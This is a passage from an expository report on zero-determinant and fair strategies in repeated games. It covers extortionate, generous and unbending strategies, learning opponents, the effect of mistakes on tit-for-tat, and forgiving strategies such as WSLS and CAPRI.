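Potential games include several standard models in economics. In Cournot competition, two firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose each unit earns a profit of 12 minus the total output. If one firm makes 6 units and the other makes 4, each unit earns 2, so the profits are 12 and 8. The strength of an output q is 12q − q², which is 36 for 6 units and 32 for 4, so the difference in strength equals the difference in profit. A firm that copies its rival's previous output will therefore earn the same as the rival in the long run. Copying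 also works in donation games where players choose how much to give, because a gift of a given size always changes the difference between the players' payoffs by the giver's cost plus the recipient's benefit.

### Keeping level with someone in another game

These results depend on both players being in the same match. Ueda (2025), in *Unbeatable imitation of a friend*, considered two identical games running side by side, where a player wants to keep level with a "friend" in the same role in the other game. The two could be shopkeepers in different towns, each with a local competitor.

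A fair ZD strategy then exists only if the player has one action that guarantees the highest payoff in the game and another that guarantees the lowest, whatever anyone else does. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't meet this condition. If the player's opponent always defects and the friend's opponent always cooperates, the player can get at most 1 point a round and the friend gets at least 3. No strategy can close that gap, however much the player remembers.

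Copying the friend works in even fewer games. Ueda proved that it is unbeatable only if a player's payoff depends on their own actions alone. Otherwise the player and the friend can make the same move forever and earn different amounts because their opponents behave differently. Ueda calls the games that pass either test "almost nonsense situations". In an ordinary match, a single pair of moves determines both payoffs, so a player who acts to change the gap between them knows which way it will move.

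### Groups

In a public goods game, each member of a group decides whether to put 1 point into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by some factor and divides it equally among all members, including those who put nothing in. Everyone receives the same share, so payoffs within a round differ only by the contributions. A player's lead over the average of the others is therefore

(share of the others who contributed) − (1 if the player contributed, 0 if not).

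In a public goods game, a player who contributes never has a positive lead, and one who keeps the point never has a negative lead, so the existence condition holds. The fair strategy, which Hilbe, Wu, Traulsen and Nowak described in 2014, is to contribute with a probability equal to the share of the others who contributed in the previous round. With one opponent, this is TFT. The group's size and the multiplier do not affect this rule, but they do matter for equalizers. Pan, Hao and colleagues found in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* (2015) that a player can fix the total payoff of the others when the group or the multiplier is small.

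The fair strategy matches only the average payoff of the other players. Suppose the organiser doubles the pot in a group of three, where one member always contributes, another never does, and the fair player contributes half the time. On average, the free rider gets 1 point per round, the steady contributor gets 0 and the fair player gets 0.5. No strategy could match both of the others, because the free rider always earns 1 point more per round than the steady contributor, whatever the third player does.

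A player who mainly wants to avoid falling behind anyone can use a stricter rule. In the paper on unexploitable games, Ueda proved that some ZD strategies make a player's long-run payoff equal the average of the best payoff that anyone else gets in each round. No single opponent can average more than that. In the public goods game, one such strategy is to contribute only if everyone else did so in the previous round. In the group of three, the strict player soon stops contributing and gets 0.67 points a round, the same as the free rider, but this leaves the contributor with −0.33.

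### Two unequal games in turn

Equalising payoffs also gets harder when the payoffs change from round to round. Nakamura and Ueda analysed the periodic prisoner's dilemma, in which two payoff tables alternate and the players swap roles each round. The average of the two tables is a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, but neither table has to be symmetric or a prisoner's dilemma itself. Nakamura and Ueda compare the game to baseball, where the teams take turns on offence and defence, though they know of no situation that it describes exactly.

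The game comes from *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025). Its payoffs can be illustrated with a coin that the players take turns owning. In each round, the non-owner either leaves the coin alone (cooperates) or tries to take it (defects). If the non-owner leaves it, the owner gets b and the non-owner gets 0. If the non-owner tries to take it, each player ends up with the coin half the time, and the owner loses c whenever the other player takes it. The owner then gets (b − c)/2 on average and the non-owner gets b/2. The owner's own move doesn't affect the payoffs. A later section covers the paper's numerical search for fair strategies.

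With b = 4 and c = 2, the coin's owner finishes the round 4 points ahead if the other player leaves the coin and 1 point behind if not. A TFT player treats the opponent's coin the way the opponent just treated the TFT player's coin, so a 4-point lead for the TFT player in one round is followed by a 4-point deficit in the next, and a 1-point deficit is followed by a 1-point lead.

For the general case, write R̄, S̄, T̄ and P̄ for the averages of a player's payoffs over the two tables, and d_R, d_S, d_T and d_P for half the difference between the tables. In one of the tables, the player's lead is

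- 2d_R after mutual cooperation and 2d_P after mutual defection;
- d_S + d_T − (T̄ − S̄) after cooperating against a defector, and d_S + d_T + (T̄ − S̄) after defecting against a cooperator.

The two leads from matching moves, d_R and d_P, are the ends of one interval, and the two from differing moves, d_S and d_T, are the ends of another. A fair ZD strategy exists if and only if one interval contains the other, a condition that Nakamura and Ueda state as pairs of inequalities. TFT is fair if and only if d_R + d_P = d_S + d_T, which means that the intervals have the same midpoint.

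The table applies both tests. The last two games have the averages 3, 0, 5 and 1 of the running example.

| Game | Leads when moves match | Leads when moves differ | Fair ZD strategy | TFT fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prisoner's dilemma | 0, 0 | −5, 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Coin game, b = 4, c = 2 | 4, −1 | −1, 4 | Yes | Yes |
| d_R = 2, others 1 | 4, 2 | −3, 7 | Yes | No |
| d_R = d_P = 1, d_S + d_T = −6 | 2, 2 | −11, −1 | No | No |

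The coin game only just meets the condition, because its two intervals coincide. For any b and c, both run from −c/2 to b.

In the third game, an opponent can exploit a TFT player by alternating two rounds of cooperation with two of defection. Every four rounds, the TFT player comes out either 2 points ahead or 2 points behind, depending on which table is in force when the pattern starts, and the opponent can choose when to start. Two changes to TFT equalise the payoffs. After defecting against a cooperator in one of the tables, the player cooperates with probability 5/7 instead of always. After cooperating against a defector in the other table, they cooperate with probability 2/5 instead of never. Nakamura and Ueda simulated both strategies against 200 randomly generated opponents for a million rounds each, and only the modified strategy equalised the payoffs.

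The condition makes intuitive sense because the player knows which move will improve their position relative to the opponent without knowing what the opponent is about to do. If the interval for differing moves is larger, that move is to defect in both tables. If the interval for matching moves is larger, it is to cooperate in one table and to defect in the other.

In the fourth game the player does not know this. In the first table, the player leads by 2 if the moves match and trails if they differ. In the second, the player trails by 2 if the moves match and leads if they differ. The opponent has the opposite interest in each table, much as in matching pennies. Random play still works, as in rock-paper-scissors. If the player cooperates with probability 3/16 in the first table and 13/16 in the second, the expected lead is −7/16 in the first and +7/16 in the second, whatever the opponent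 does.

### Unequal players

The players' advantages cancel out over time in the periodic game, but not in the first section's donation game, where Ann always gives up 1 point to give Ben 3, and Ben always gives up 2 to give Ann 3. Ueda's existence condition doesn't assume a symmetric game, so it can be applied to each player separately.

| | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff | Ben's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
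| Both give | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Only Ben gives | 3 | −2 | −5 |
| Only Ann gives | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| Neither gives | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only Ben, who has the higher costs, can force equal payoffs in this game. He never leads when he gives and never trails when he doesn't, so he has a fair ZD strategy. Under the construction, he gives with probability 4/5 after Ann has given and never after she has not. If Ann always gives, both then earn 1.4 points a round. Ann has no fair strategy of any kind, because if Ben always gives, she is 1 point ahead when she gives and 5 points ahead when she doesn't.

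Larger differences between the players can prevent either from equalising payoffs. If Ann also received 6 points a round from another source, Ben would score less than her in every round, whatever either of them did.

Even where Ben can equalise their earnings, Ann might prefer equal giving, which either of them could enforce with TFT. If he equalises them, she earns 0.6 points a round less than if both always gave and he earns 0.4 more, so their combined earnings fall.

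McAvoy and Hauert (2016) note in *Autocratic strategies for alternating games* that taking turns also usually puts players in unequal positions, because moving first matters or one player moves more often.

A fair strategy may also not exist when a player cannot see what the opponent really earns. Liu, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency*, added a private cost to the prisoner's dilemma, which players incur when they act against their own inclination, for example by cooperating when they would rather defect. Each player sees both actions but only their own inclination. They proved that no ZD strategy exists in this game, and therefore no fair one. The same pair of actions can give the opponent different payoffs depending on the opponent's inclination, so a player cannot tell how large a gap to correct. Under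 some conditions a player can still force an inequality, such as always earning more than the opponent.

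## How an opponent responds to fair, extortionate and generous strategies

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a player X can choose an extortionate or generous strategy instead of a fair one. Both kinds enforce the relation

π_X − O = χ(π_Y − O),

with χ above 1. The baseline O is P for an extortionate player and R for a generous one. With χ = 3, the extortionate player gains three points over P for every point that the opponent gains, and the generous player falls three points short of R for every point that the opponent falls short. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin added the generous strategies in a commentary published the same year as Press and Dyson's paper.

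### Three payoff lines

On a graph with the user's payoff on the horizontal axis, the extortionate line in the running example starts at (1, 1) and runs below the diagonal. The generous line runs above the diagonal and ends at (3, 3). At χ = 1, both lines lie on the diagonal.

The probabilities that enforce these lines are

- p_CC = 1 − φ(χ − 1)(R − O)
- p_CD = 1 − φ[χ(T − O) + (O − S)]
- p_DC = φ[χ(O − S) + (T − O)]
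- p_DD = φ(χ − 1)(O − P).

The parameter φ is a positive number small enough to keep all four probabilities between 0 and 1. It affects how quickly the player reacts but not which line they enforce. Setting χ = 1 gives the fair family, (1, 1 − k, k, 0), with k = φ(T − S). Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, therefore treat TFT as a limiting case of generosity, though TFT is equally a limiting case of extortion.

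With χ = 3 and the largest possible φ, the extortionate strategy is (0.692, 0, 0.538, 0) and the generous one is (1, 0.182, 1, 0.364). The table gives the user's long-run payoff first and the opponent's second.

| Opponent | Extortionate | TFT | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73, 1.91 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Alternates | 2.73, 1.58 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.32, 2.77 |
| Always defects | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.69, 2.23 |

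Against an unconditional cooperator, the extortionate player stops cooperating with probability 4/13 each round and starts again with probability 7/13. They therefore cooperate in 7 rounds out of 11, often enough to leave the opponent better off than under mutual defection. Against an unconditional defector, the generous player cooperates in 4 rounds out of 13 and gets nothing in return.

Extortioners do badly against each other. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) points out that two extortioners hold each other's surplus over P, the payoff for mutual defection, to zero. For example, if each must gain three times as much over P as the other, neither can gain anything. Two generous players, by contrast, get 3 points each.

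### Opponents who want a high payoff

In the long run, a fair player and its opponent earn the same average payoff, so the opponent can't get ahead and can earn more only by raising the total the two earn together. In the running example, that total rises with each cooperator, so an opponent who wants a high payoff should cooperate in every round. If T + S were greater than 2R, taking turns defecting would produce a larger total, and cooperating in every round would no longer be the best reply.

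Full cooperation is also the best reply to the extortionate and generous strategies when 2R exceeds T + S, because their payoff lines slope upwards too. Of the three strategies, however, the fair one, TFT, gives the opponent the strongest incentive to cooperate. An opponent who switches from constant defection to constant cooperation gains 2 points a round against TFT, 0.91 against the extortionate player and 0.77 against the generous one. The extortionate player keeps most of the benefit of the switch, while the generous player already gives a defector much of what cooperation would earn.

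Press and Dyson conjectured from simulations that an opponent who keeps making small improvements to their own payoff can reach full cooperation against an extortioner. In 2014 Jing Chen and Aleksey Zinger proved the stronger result that, if 2P < T + S < 2R, every path of such improvements ends at the highest payoff available. This holds against any ZD strategy with a positive χ, including the fair ones, and the opponent needs neither goodwill nor knowledge of the strategy they are facing.

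In *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games*, Mirani and McAvoy (2021) showed that both halves of the payoff condition matter. They simulated selfish learners who repeatedly adjust their four probabilities in whichever direction raises their payoff fastest. In a game with R = 2, S = −1, T = 7 and P = 0, taking turns gives a higher payoff than steady cooperation. Against the fair strategy (1, 0.12, 0.88, 0), about 84% of 100,000 learners with random starting points reached the best available payoff of 2.79. The rest stopped at 2.67 or at 2, the payoff for steady cooperation.

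With R = 4, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 3, some learners got stuck at mutual defection instead. Here T + S is less than 2P, so a round in which only one player cooperates is worse for the pair than one in which neither does. If a defector starts to cooperate occasionally, the result is mostly such rounds, and their own payoff falls. Mirani and McAvoy tried 100 ZD strategies in this game, with χ from 1 to 20, and about 15% of learners on average ended up defecting. A learner who gets stuck against a fair player still earns the same as that player, but both earn less than they would by both cooperating.

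Against strategies outside the ZD family, learners can get stuck on a poor response even with the usual payoffs. Against the strategy (0.997, 0.005, 0.018, 0.015), about 61% of Mirani and McAvoy's learners settled on constant defection, which earned 1.06, although constant cooperation would have earned 2.57.

Chen and Zinger's theorem assumes an endless game. *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2021) extends it to games that may end, under the same payoff condition and with δ high enough for ZD strategies to exist. In these games the learner must also choose a first move. Early in learning, defecting in the first round sometimes gives the learner a higher payoff, but once it has learned to cooperate in later rounds, cooperating in the first round does too. The extension does not cover exactly fair strategies,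 which require an endless game.

### Opponents who want to be ahead

An opponent who cares only about how their payoff compares with the other player's has no reason to cooperate with a fair player, because the long-run payoff gap is zero whatever they do. If they value even a small one-off lead, they will prefer to defect, since that puts them 5 points ahead of a TFT player who opens with cooperation.

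Extortionate and generous players give such an opponent a stronger reason to defect. Against the extortionate strategy in the table, a cooperator finishes 1.82 points a round behind, while a defector ties. Against the generous strategy, a cooperator ties and a defector finishes 1.54 points ahead.

Many opponents probably care about both their own payoff and the gap. Suppose that Y tries to maximise

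π_Y + w(π_Y − π_X),

where w is the weight they put on being ahead. Against a fair player the second term is zero, so Y should cooperate however large w is. Against an extortionate or generous player, the payoff relation implies that each extra point for Y changes this sum by 1 − w(χ − 1). Cooperation is then worthwhile only if w is less than 1/(χ − 1). At χ = 3 the limit is 0.5, so an opponent who values a point of lead at more than half a point of their own income will defect against either strategy. A fair strategy therefore works on a wider range of opponents than the other two, and fails only with those who put no value at all on their own payoff. This matters in practice because people often refuse to cooperate fully with extortionate programs, as a later section describes.

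### Partners and rivals

Hilbe and colleagues used the same two aims to classify strategies. A player using a partner strategy never defects first, and if that player gets less than R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, so does the opponent. The opponent therefore gains nothing by holding a partner below R. A rival strategy guarantees its user at least as high a payoff as the opponent's. According to *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020), some authors call partner strategies "good", and others call rival strategies "unbeatable", "competitive" or "defensible".

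For memory-one strategies, Hilbe and colleagues reduced both definitions to conditions that are easy to check. A partner must cooperate in the first round and after mutual cooperation (p_CC = 1), and must satisfy

δ(T − R)p_DD + (1 − δ)(T − R) < δ(R − P)(1 − p_CD)

δ(T − R)p_DC + (1 − δ)(T − R) < δ(R − S)(1 − p_CD).

Each inequality means that a specific opponent earns less than R. The first opponent always defects. The second defects in the first round and after any round of mutual cooperation, and otherwise cooperates, so it takes a quick profit and then makes amends. If a strategy keeps both of these opponents below R, it does the same to every other opponent who tries to keep its user below R.

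A rival must defect in the first round and after mutual defection (p_DD = 0), and must satisfy δ(p_CD + p_DC) ≤ 1. In an endless game, a rival can either cooperate or defect in the first round.

With the payoffs used throughout this report and δ = 1, the two partner inequalities become p_DD < 1 − p_CD and 2p_DC < 3(1 − p_CD). The table applies these conditions to several strategies, all of which open with cooperation except the extortionate one.

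| Strategy | Partner | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionate (0.692, 0, 0.538, 0) | No | Yes |
| TFT (1, 0, 1, 0) | Yes | Yes |
| Generous (1, 0.182, 1, 0.364) | Yes | No |
| WSLS (1, 0, 0, 1) | No | No |

WSLS narrowly fails to be a partner, because an unconditional defector earns exactly 3 against it. The rest of the fair family, like TFT, belongs to both classes. For (1, 1 − k, k, 0), the partner inequalities are 0 < k and 2k < 3k, and p_CD + p_DC = 1.

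A player can be both a partner and a rival without being fair. One example is the trigger strategy (1, 0, 0, 0), which cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Against an opponent who defects once and then always cooperates, it ends up earning 5 points a round to the opponent's 0. A fair player must also never earn more than the opponent. Hilbe and colleagues call strategies that meet this condition submissive, and showed that in an endless game they need p_CC = 1 and p_CD + p_DC ≥ 1. Combining this with the rival condition gives p_CC = 1, p_DD = 0 and p_CD + p_DC = 1. These conditions describe the fair family and the trivial strategy of always repeating one's own last move.

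If the game may end, no strategy can be both a partner and a rival, because a partner must start by cooperating and a rival must start by defecting. In the running example, TFT is a partner if δ exceeds 2/3, which means the game lasts more than three rounds on average. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* adds that TFT and trigger strategies combine the two roles only if neither player ever makes a mistake.

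The partner conditions do not depend on the players moving at the same time. *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions* (2025) gives conditions for donation games with asynchronous moves. These match the conditions for simultaneous play with δ = 1, except that they also allow equality. TFT meets them because giving costs less than the benefit it provides. The paper also derives conditions for games in which that benefit switches between a high and a low value.

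### Making extortion unprofitable

The case for giving in to an extortioner assumes that the extortioner will never change. In Chen and Fu's (2023) model, in *Outlearning extortioners*, the other player's strategy stays fixed instead, and the extortioner adjusts χ to earn as much as possible. They define an unbending strategy as a fixed memory-one strategy against which the extortioner's payoff falls whenever χ rises and does not depend on φ. Against such a strategy, the extortioner does best by lowering χ to 1, which makes the extortioner's own strategy fair.

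The table shows how an extortioner's choice of χ affects both players' payoffs, with the extortioner's listed first. The last column uses PSO Gambler, a strategy researchers found with particle swarm optimisation, a computer search method. Its probabilities are (1, 0.5217, 0, 0.1205).

| Extortioner's χ | Against a full cooperator | Against the generous strategy | Against PSO Gambler |
|---|---|---|---|
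| 1 (TFT) | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| 2 | 3.50, 2.25 | 2.60, 1.80 | 1.99, 1.50 |
| 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.50, 1.50 | 1.91, 1.30 |
| 10 | 4.13, 1.31 | 2.38, 1.14 | 1.84, 1.08 |

An extortioner who raises χ earns more against the full cooperator but less against the other two opponents. Against the generous player, the extortioner earns less because each player enforces a line, and the payoffs must lie where the two lines cross. Raising χ tilts the extortioner's line away from the diagonal, which moves the crossing point down the generous player's line, away from (3, 3).

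An unbending strategy does not necessarily equalise payoffs. PSO Gambler earns less than the extortioner in every row except the first, and against an unconditional defector it earns 0.80 to the defector's 1.81. The payoffs become equal only if the extortioner decides that it would earn more by playing fairly. Until then, against an extortioner with χ = 3, PSO Gambler earns 0.61 points a round less than a full cooperator would. A player who expects the extortioner never to adapt would therefore do better to cooperate fully.

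TFT is fair but does not quite meet the definition of unbending. Its line meets every extortionate line at (1, 1), so an extortioner gets 1 point whether χ is 10 or 1.01, and gets 3 only when χ is exactly 1. Chen and Fu therefore treat TFT as a boundary case. An extortioner who lowers χ gradually sees no improvement before reaching 1 and might stop trying. Selfish learners do come to cooperate with TFT, because they can also start cooperating after mutual defection, which an extortioner never does.

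Chen and Fu found four forms that an unbending strategy can take, with further limits on the probabilities in most of them.

| Class | Form, with the unbending player's own move first | Examples and restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| A | p_CC = 1, p_DC = 0 | PSO Gambler; also WSLS if T + S < 2P |
| B | p_CD = p_DC = 0 | Only possible if T + S < 2P |
| C | p_CC = p_CD = p_DC | (1, 1, 1, 0) lies on the boundary |
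| D | ZD strategies with a baseline above P and χ > 1 | All generous strategies |

With the usual payoffs, an extortioner earns more against WSLS as χ rises. It gets little more than 2 points when χ is close to 1, 2.36 when χ = 3, and up to 2.67 as χ grows further. The result reverses when T + S is less than 2P. For example, with R = 1, S = −3, T = 2 and P = 0, an extortioner with χ = 2 gets −0.45 and the WSLS player gets −0.23. The extortioner still enforces the same relation between the payoffs, but both are now below P, so its loss is twice its opponent's. Raising χ to 3 lowers the extortioner's payoff to −0.52 and raises the WSLS player's to −0.17. WSLS outperforms every extortioner in such games, though both players would have earned more by defecting throughout.

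Extortioners stop being rivals under the same payoff condition, T + S < 2P, because p_CD + p_DC, which equals 1 + φ(χ − 1)(2P − T − S) for their strategies, then exceeds 1.

### How far unbending players can steer others

In *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023), Chen and Fu studied a selfish learner in the donation game that need not be an extortioner. The learner can adjust its probabilities of cooperating after the opponent cooperates and after the opponent defects. Against a class D player, it always ends up cooperating whenever its opponent has just cooperated.

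Class A players are less reliable at leading a learner to cooperate. Full cooperation is sure to be the learner's best option only if b/c is at least (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.62, and even then the learner may not find it. In an example from Chen and Fu, the unbending strategy is (1, 0.75, 0, 0.3125) when b = 4 and c = 1. Against this strategy, a learner who never cooperates after a defection and returns cooperation with a probability below 1/7 gets a lower payoff by cooperating slightly more. The learner may therefore drift towards constant defection and earn 2.22 instead of 3.

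In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu also let both players adapt, at different speeds. They report that an unbending player can still bring about fairness and cooperation while learning quickly, as long as they remain partly unbending. This condition matters because an unbending player who maximises their own payoff against a slow extortioner has a strong incentive to become more cooperative. Press and Dyson's result and Chen and Fu's are both correct, and which one applies depends largely on which player is more willing or able to keep their strategy fixed.

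An unbending player who wants to resist only extortioners must first recognise them, which Chen and Fu acknowledge is difficult with an unfamiliar opponent. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) offers some evidence that more elaborate strategies can do this. In a tournament of 204 strategies, the best performers cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones, a distinction no memory-one player can make. A fair player does not need to recognise its opponent, because the same rule equalises payoffs against everyone.

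Chen and Fu also simulated evolution in a population of 100 players with the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1. Higher-scoring strategies tended to spread, and new ones appeared rarely. TFT, PSO Gambler and a generous strategy with χ = 2 were all more common than average, whether payoffs had a weak or a strong effect on reproduction. Extortioners almost disappeared when the effect was strong. Chen and Fu chose the small set of strategies in the simulations, so the results are weak evidence about what evolution would produce from a wider range, which a later section covers.

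Judging by the payoffs, unbending behaviour seems to be only part of the reason for this success. Two PSO Gamblers earn 3 points each when they meet, while two extortioners earn 1 each. In a large population, this difference matters more than the extortioner's advantage in a direct match, where an extortioner with χ = 2 earns 2 points and PSO Gambler earns 1.5. By Chen and Fu's calculation, selection favours PSO Gambler over this extortioner in any population of three or more. In a population of two, the extortioner wins because the two play only each other. By the same calculation, TFT ties with the extortioner in a population of two, since they earn the same when they meet, and has the advantage in any population of three or more.

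## What mistakes do to a fair strategy

So far, every player has made the move they intended and seen the opponent's move correctly. Real players sometimes fail at one or the other. An execution error is an unintended move, such as pressing the wrong button, and both players see the result. An observation error is a misreading of the opponent's move, so the two players remember the round differently. *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors* (Mamiya and Ichinose, 2019) calls them implementation errors and perception errors.

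### Payoffs stay nearly equal

Suppose a TFT player makes the wrong move with probability ε in each round, and the opponent cooperates in a share ρ of rounds. The TFT player then cooperates with probability 1 − ε after a cooperation and ε after a defection, so their cooperation rate is

(1 − ε)ρ + ε(1 − ρ) = ρ + ε(1 − 2ρ).

The payoff gap depends only on the difference between the two players' cooperation rates, which gives

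π_X − π_Y = (T − S)ε(2ρ − 1).

With ε = 0.01 and the usual payoffs, the gap is at most 0.05 points per round. The TFT player scores higher than the opponent if the opponent mostly cooperates, since each slip then exploits a cooperator, and lower if the opponent mostly defects.

With errors, however, the gap in total payoffs can grow without limit. Without errors, a TFT player and an opponent are never more than 5 points apart. With 1% errors, a TFT player facing an unconditional cooperator is about 500 points ahead after 10,000 rounds. No strategy can avoid this completely, because a player who sometimes defects by accident cannot match an opponent who never defects.

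Mistakes move slower copiers further from equal payoffs. A player with k = 0.2 who defects by mistake against a cooperator takes about five rounds to start cooperating again, and the payoff gap at ε = 0.01 is 0.23 points per round.

### The echo of one defection

Errors do much more damage when both players use TFT. In the table, Ann and Ben play the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and Ben defects by mistake in round 2.

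| Round | Ann | Ben | Points (Ann, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 3, 3 |
| 2 | C | D (mistake) | 0, 5 |
| 3 | D | C | 5, 0 |
| 4 | C | D | 0, 5 |
| 5 | D | C | 5, 0 |
| 6 | C | C (mistake) | 3, 3 |

In round 3, Ann copies Ben's defection, while Ben copies her earlier cooperation. They then take turns defecting until one of them slips again. In round 6, Ben should defect but cooperates by accident, which restores mutual cooperation. If Ann had slipped in that round instead, both would have defected until the next mistake.

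If mistakes are rare, the match therefore consists of long phases of cooperation, alternation and mutual defection. A mistake during cooperation or mutual defection starts a phase of alternation. A mistake during alternation is equally likely to lead to cooperation or mutual defection. All phases last equally long on average, about 50 rounds at ε = 0.01, and every second phase is alternation. Ann and Ben thus spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes and average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round. Rarer mistakes lengthen the phases without changing their shares of the match, so even a one-in-a-million error rate lowers the average from 3 to 2.25 if the game is long enough.

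Fair strategies with k strictly between 0 and 1 do even worse. A mistake has the same effect as a mismatched opening, so two players using such a strategy average only 2 points when mistakes are rare.

### Why retaliating can be irrational

A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by being the only one to switch. In the running example, two TFT players are in a Nash equilibrium without errors if δ is at least 2/3. But TFT fails a stricter standard, subgame perfection, which requires the strategies to remain best replies after every possible history, including those that only a mistake could produce.

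If Ann defects after Ben's slip in round 2, as TFT requires, she earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, a long-run payoff of 5/(1 + δ) from that point. If she ignores the slip and then goes back to TFT, both players cooperate from then on and she earns 3 each round. Retaliating is therefore worthwhile only if δ is at most 2/3. But a player who defects on purpose sets off the same alternation and also earns 5/(1 + δ), so TFT deters deliberate defection only if δ is at least 2/3.

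At the remaining value, δ = 2/3, TFT fails because a player can gain by cooperating once when both are defecting. That player then earns 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, which is worth 5δ/(1 + δ). This is more than the 1 point from continued defection whenever δ is above 1/4. TFT is therefore not subgame perfect at any δ with these payoffs.

The objection concerns whether a rational player would stick to TFT. It doesn't affect the payoff equality, which holds for anyone who follows the rule, but it does matter in practice. If both players slip 1% of the time, a TFT player who meets another can raise their payoff from 2.25 to 2.96 by switching to unconditional cooperation. Once mistakes are possible, two TFT players are therefore not even in an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

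### Two ways to forgive

Generous TFT is the strategy (1, q, 1, q). Its user always returns cooperation but forgives a defection with probability q, which eventually ends the retaliation. WSLS also recovers from mistakes, without randomness. If Ann and Ben both use WSLS and Ben defects by mistake, Ann gets 0 and switches to defection, while Ben gets 5 and keeps defecting. Both then get 1 point, count it as a loss, and switch back to cooperation.

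The table compares these strategies with TFT. The middle column is for players who each make mistakes 1% of the time, and the last column is for players who make none.

| Strategy | Average payoff against itself | Against an unconditional defector: own payoff, opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | 2.25 | 1, 1 |
| Generous TFT, q = 0.1 | 2.91 | 0.9, 1.4 |
| Generous TFT, q = 0.3 | 2.97 | 0.7, 2.2 |
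| WSLS | 2.95 | 0.5, 3 |

A little forgiveness recovers most of the lost cooperation. The generous player still earns less than any opponent who defects, by (T − S)q(1 − ρ) points per round, but a small q keeps this gap small. In the running example, generous TFT is a partner strategy as long as q is below 1/3, but it is not a rival strategy.

With one round of memory, a player cannot keep both properties. A rival needs p_DD = 0 and p_CD + p_DC ≤ 1. Suppose two players both use such a strategy, with p_CC = 1, and one of them makes a mistake. The chance that both cooperate in the next round is p_CD × p_DC, and the chance that both defect is (1 − p_CD)(1 − p_DC), which is at least as large. The pair therefore spends at least as much time in mutual defection as in mutual cooperation. If mistakes are rare, the pair cannot average more than the 2.25 points that TFT players get.

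### Friendly rivals

A partner must forgive an accidental defection and a rival must punish a deliberate one, but the two kinds of defection look the same. In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, Yohsuke Murase and Seung Ki Baek searched for strategies that use a longer memory to do both. They call a strategy a friendly rival if it is both efficient and defensible. A strategy is efficient if two players who use it cooperate almost all the time when execution errors are rare. It is defensible if, without errors, it is a rival whatever the opening moves.

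They considered only deterministic strategies, which never randomise. Of the 65,536 that look back two rounds, 8 are friendly rivals. With three rounds of memory there are about 18 quintillion strategies, and a supercomputer search found roughly 7 trillion friendly rivals among them, or one in 2.6 million. Murase and Baek picked out one that people can easily follow, named CAPRI after its five rules:

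1. Cooperate if both players have been cooperating.
2. Accept punishment after defecting by mistake, by continuing to cooperate.
3. Punish an opponent who breaks off mutual cooperation by defecting once, then cooperate again.
4. Recover cooperation if either player cooperates during mutual defection.
5. In all other cases, defect.

Here is how two CAPRI players recover when Ben defects by mistake. The histories list each player's last three moves, oldest first.

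| Round | Ann's history | Ben's history | Ann's move | Ben's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CCC | CCC | C | D (mistake) |
| 2 | CCC | CCD | D (punishes) | C (accepts) |
| 3 | CCD | CDC | C | C |
| 4 | CDC | DCC | C | C |
| 5 | DCC | CCC | C | C |
| 6 | CCC | CCC | C | C |

Ben gains 5 points in round 1 and Ann gains 5 in round 2, so they finish level. This is the fastest recovery possible, because a defensible player has to defect at least once in response. Ben can't profit by defecting on purpose and then accepting the punishment, because each player gets 5 points over the two rounds instead of the 6 they would get from steady cooperation.

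CAPRI needs the third round of memory to track who defected first. If Ann remembered only two rounds, Ben could defect, cooperate while she punished him, and then defect again. To Ann, the new defection would look like punishment for her own last move, and she would accept it. Ben could then repeat a three-round cycle in which he earns 5, 5 and 0 while she earns 0, 0 and 5.

A friendly rival protects its user from being beaten, but it does not have to be fair to the opponent. Murase and Baek also wanted strategies that earn more than an unconditional cooperator when mistakes occur, and CAPRI does. If a CAPRI player defects by mistake against someone who always cooperates, the player then cooperates once, expecting punishment, but none comes. The first four rules do not cover this history, so the player starts defecting and continues until two more mistakes occur in consecutive rounds. When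 mistakes are rare, the CAPRI player gets nearly 5 points a round in the long run and the cooperator nearly 0. A TFT player with a 1% error rate would be only 0.05 points a round ahead of the cooperator.

TFT-ATFT, one of the eight friendly rivals with a two-round memory, stays closer to fairness than CAPRI. Its user normally plays TFT, but after defecting by mistake, they do the opposite of what TFT would do until both players are cooperating again. Recovery takes one round longer than with CAPRI. Murase and Baek matched both strategies against randomly generated opponents with three rounds of memory. CAPRI's user outscored most of them, whereas payoffs in TFT-ATFT's matches were mostly equal. The exception is naive cooperators, whom TFT-ATFT also exploits.

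### Zero-determinant strategies with more memory

An alternative to searching for friendly rivals is to extend the algebra of ZD strategies to longer memories. Ueda (2020), in *Memory-two zero-determinant strategies in repeated games*, showed that a player who remembers two rounds can enforce relations that involve not just average payoffs but also products of payoffs from successive rounds. Write L for a player's lead in one round and L′ for their lead in the next. Ueda's "extended TFT" enforces

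average of L × L′ = (T − S) × average of L.

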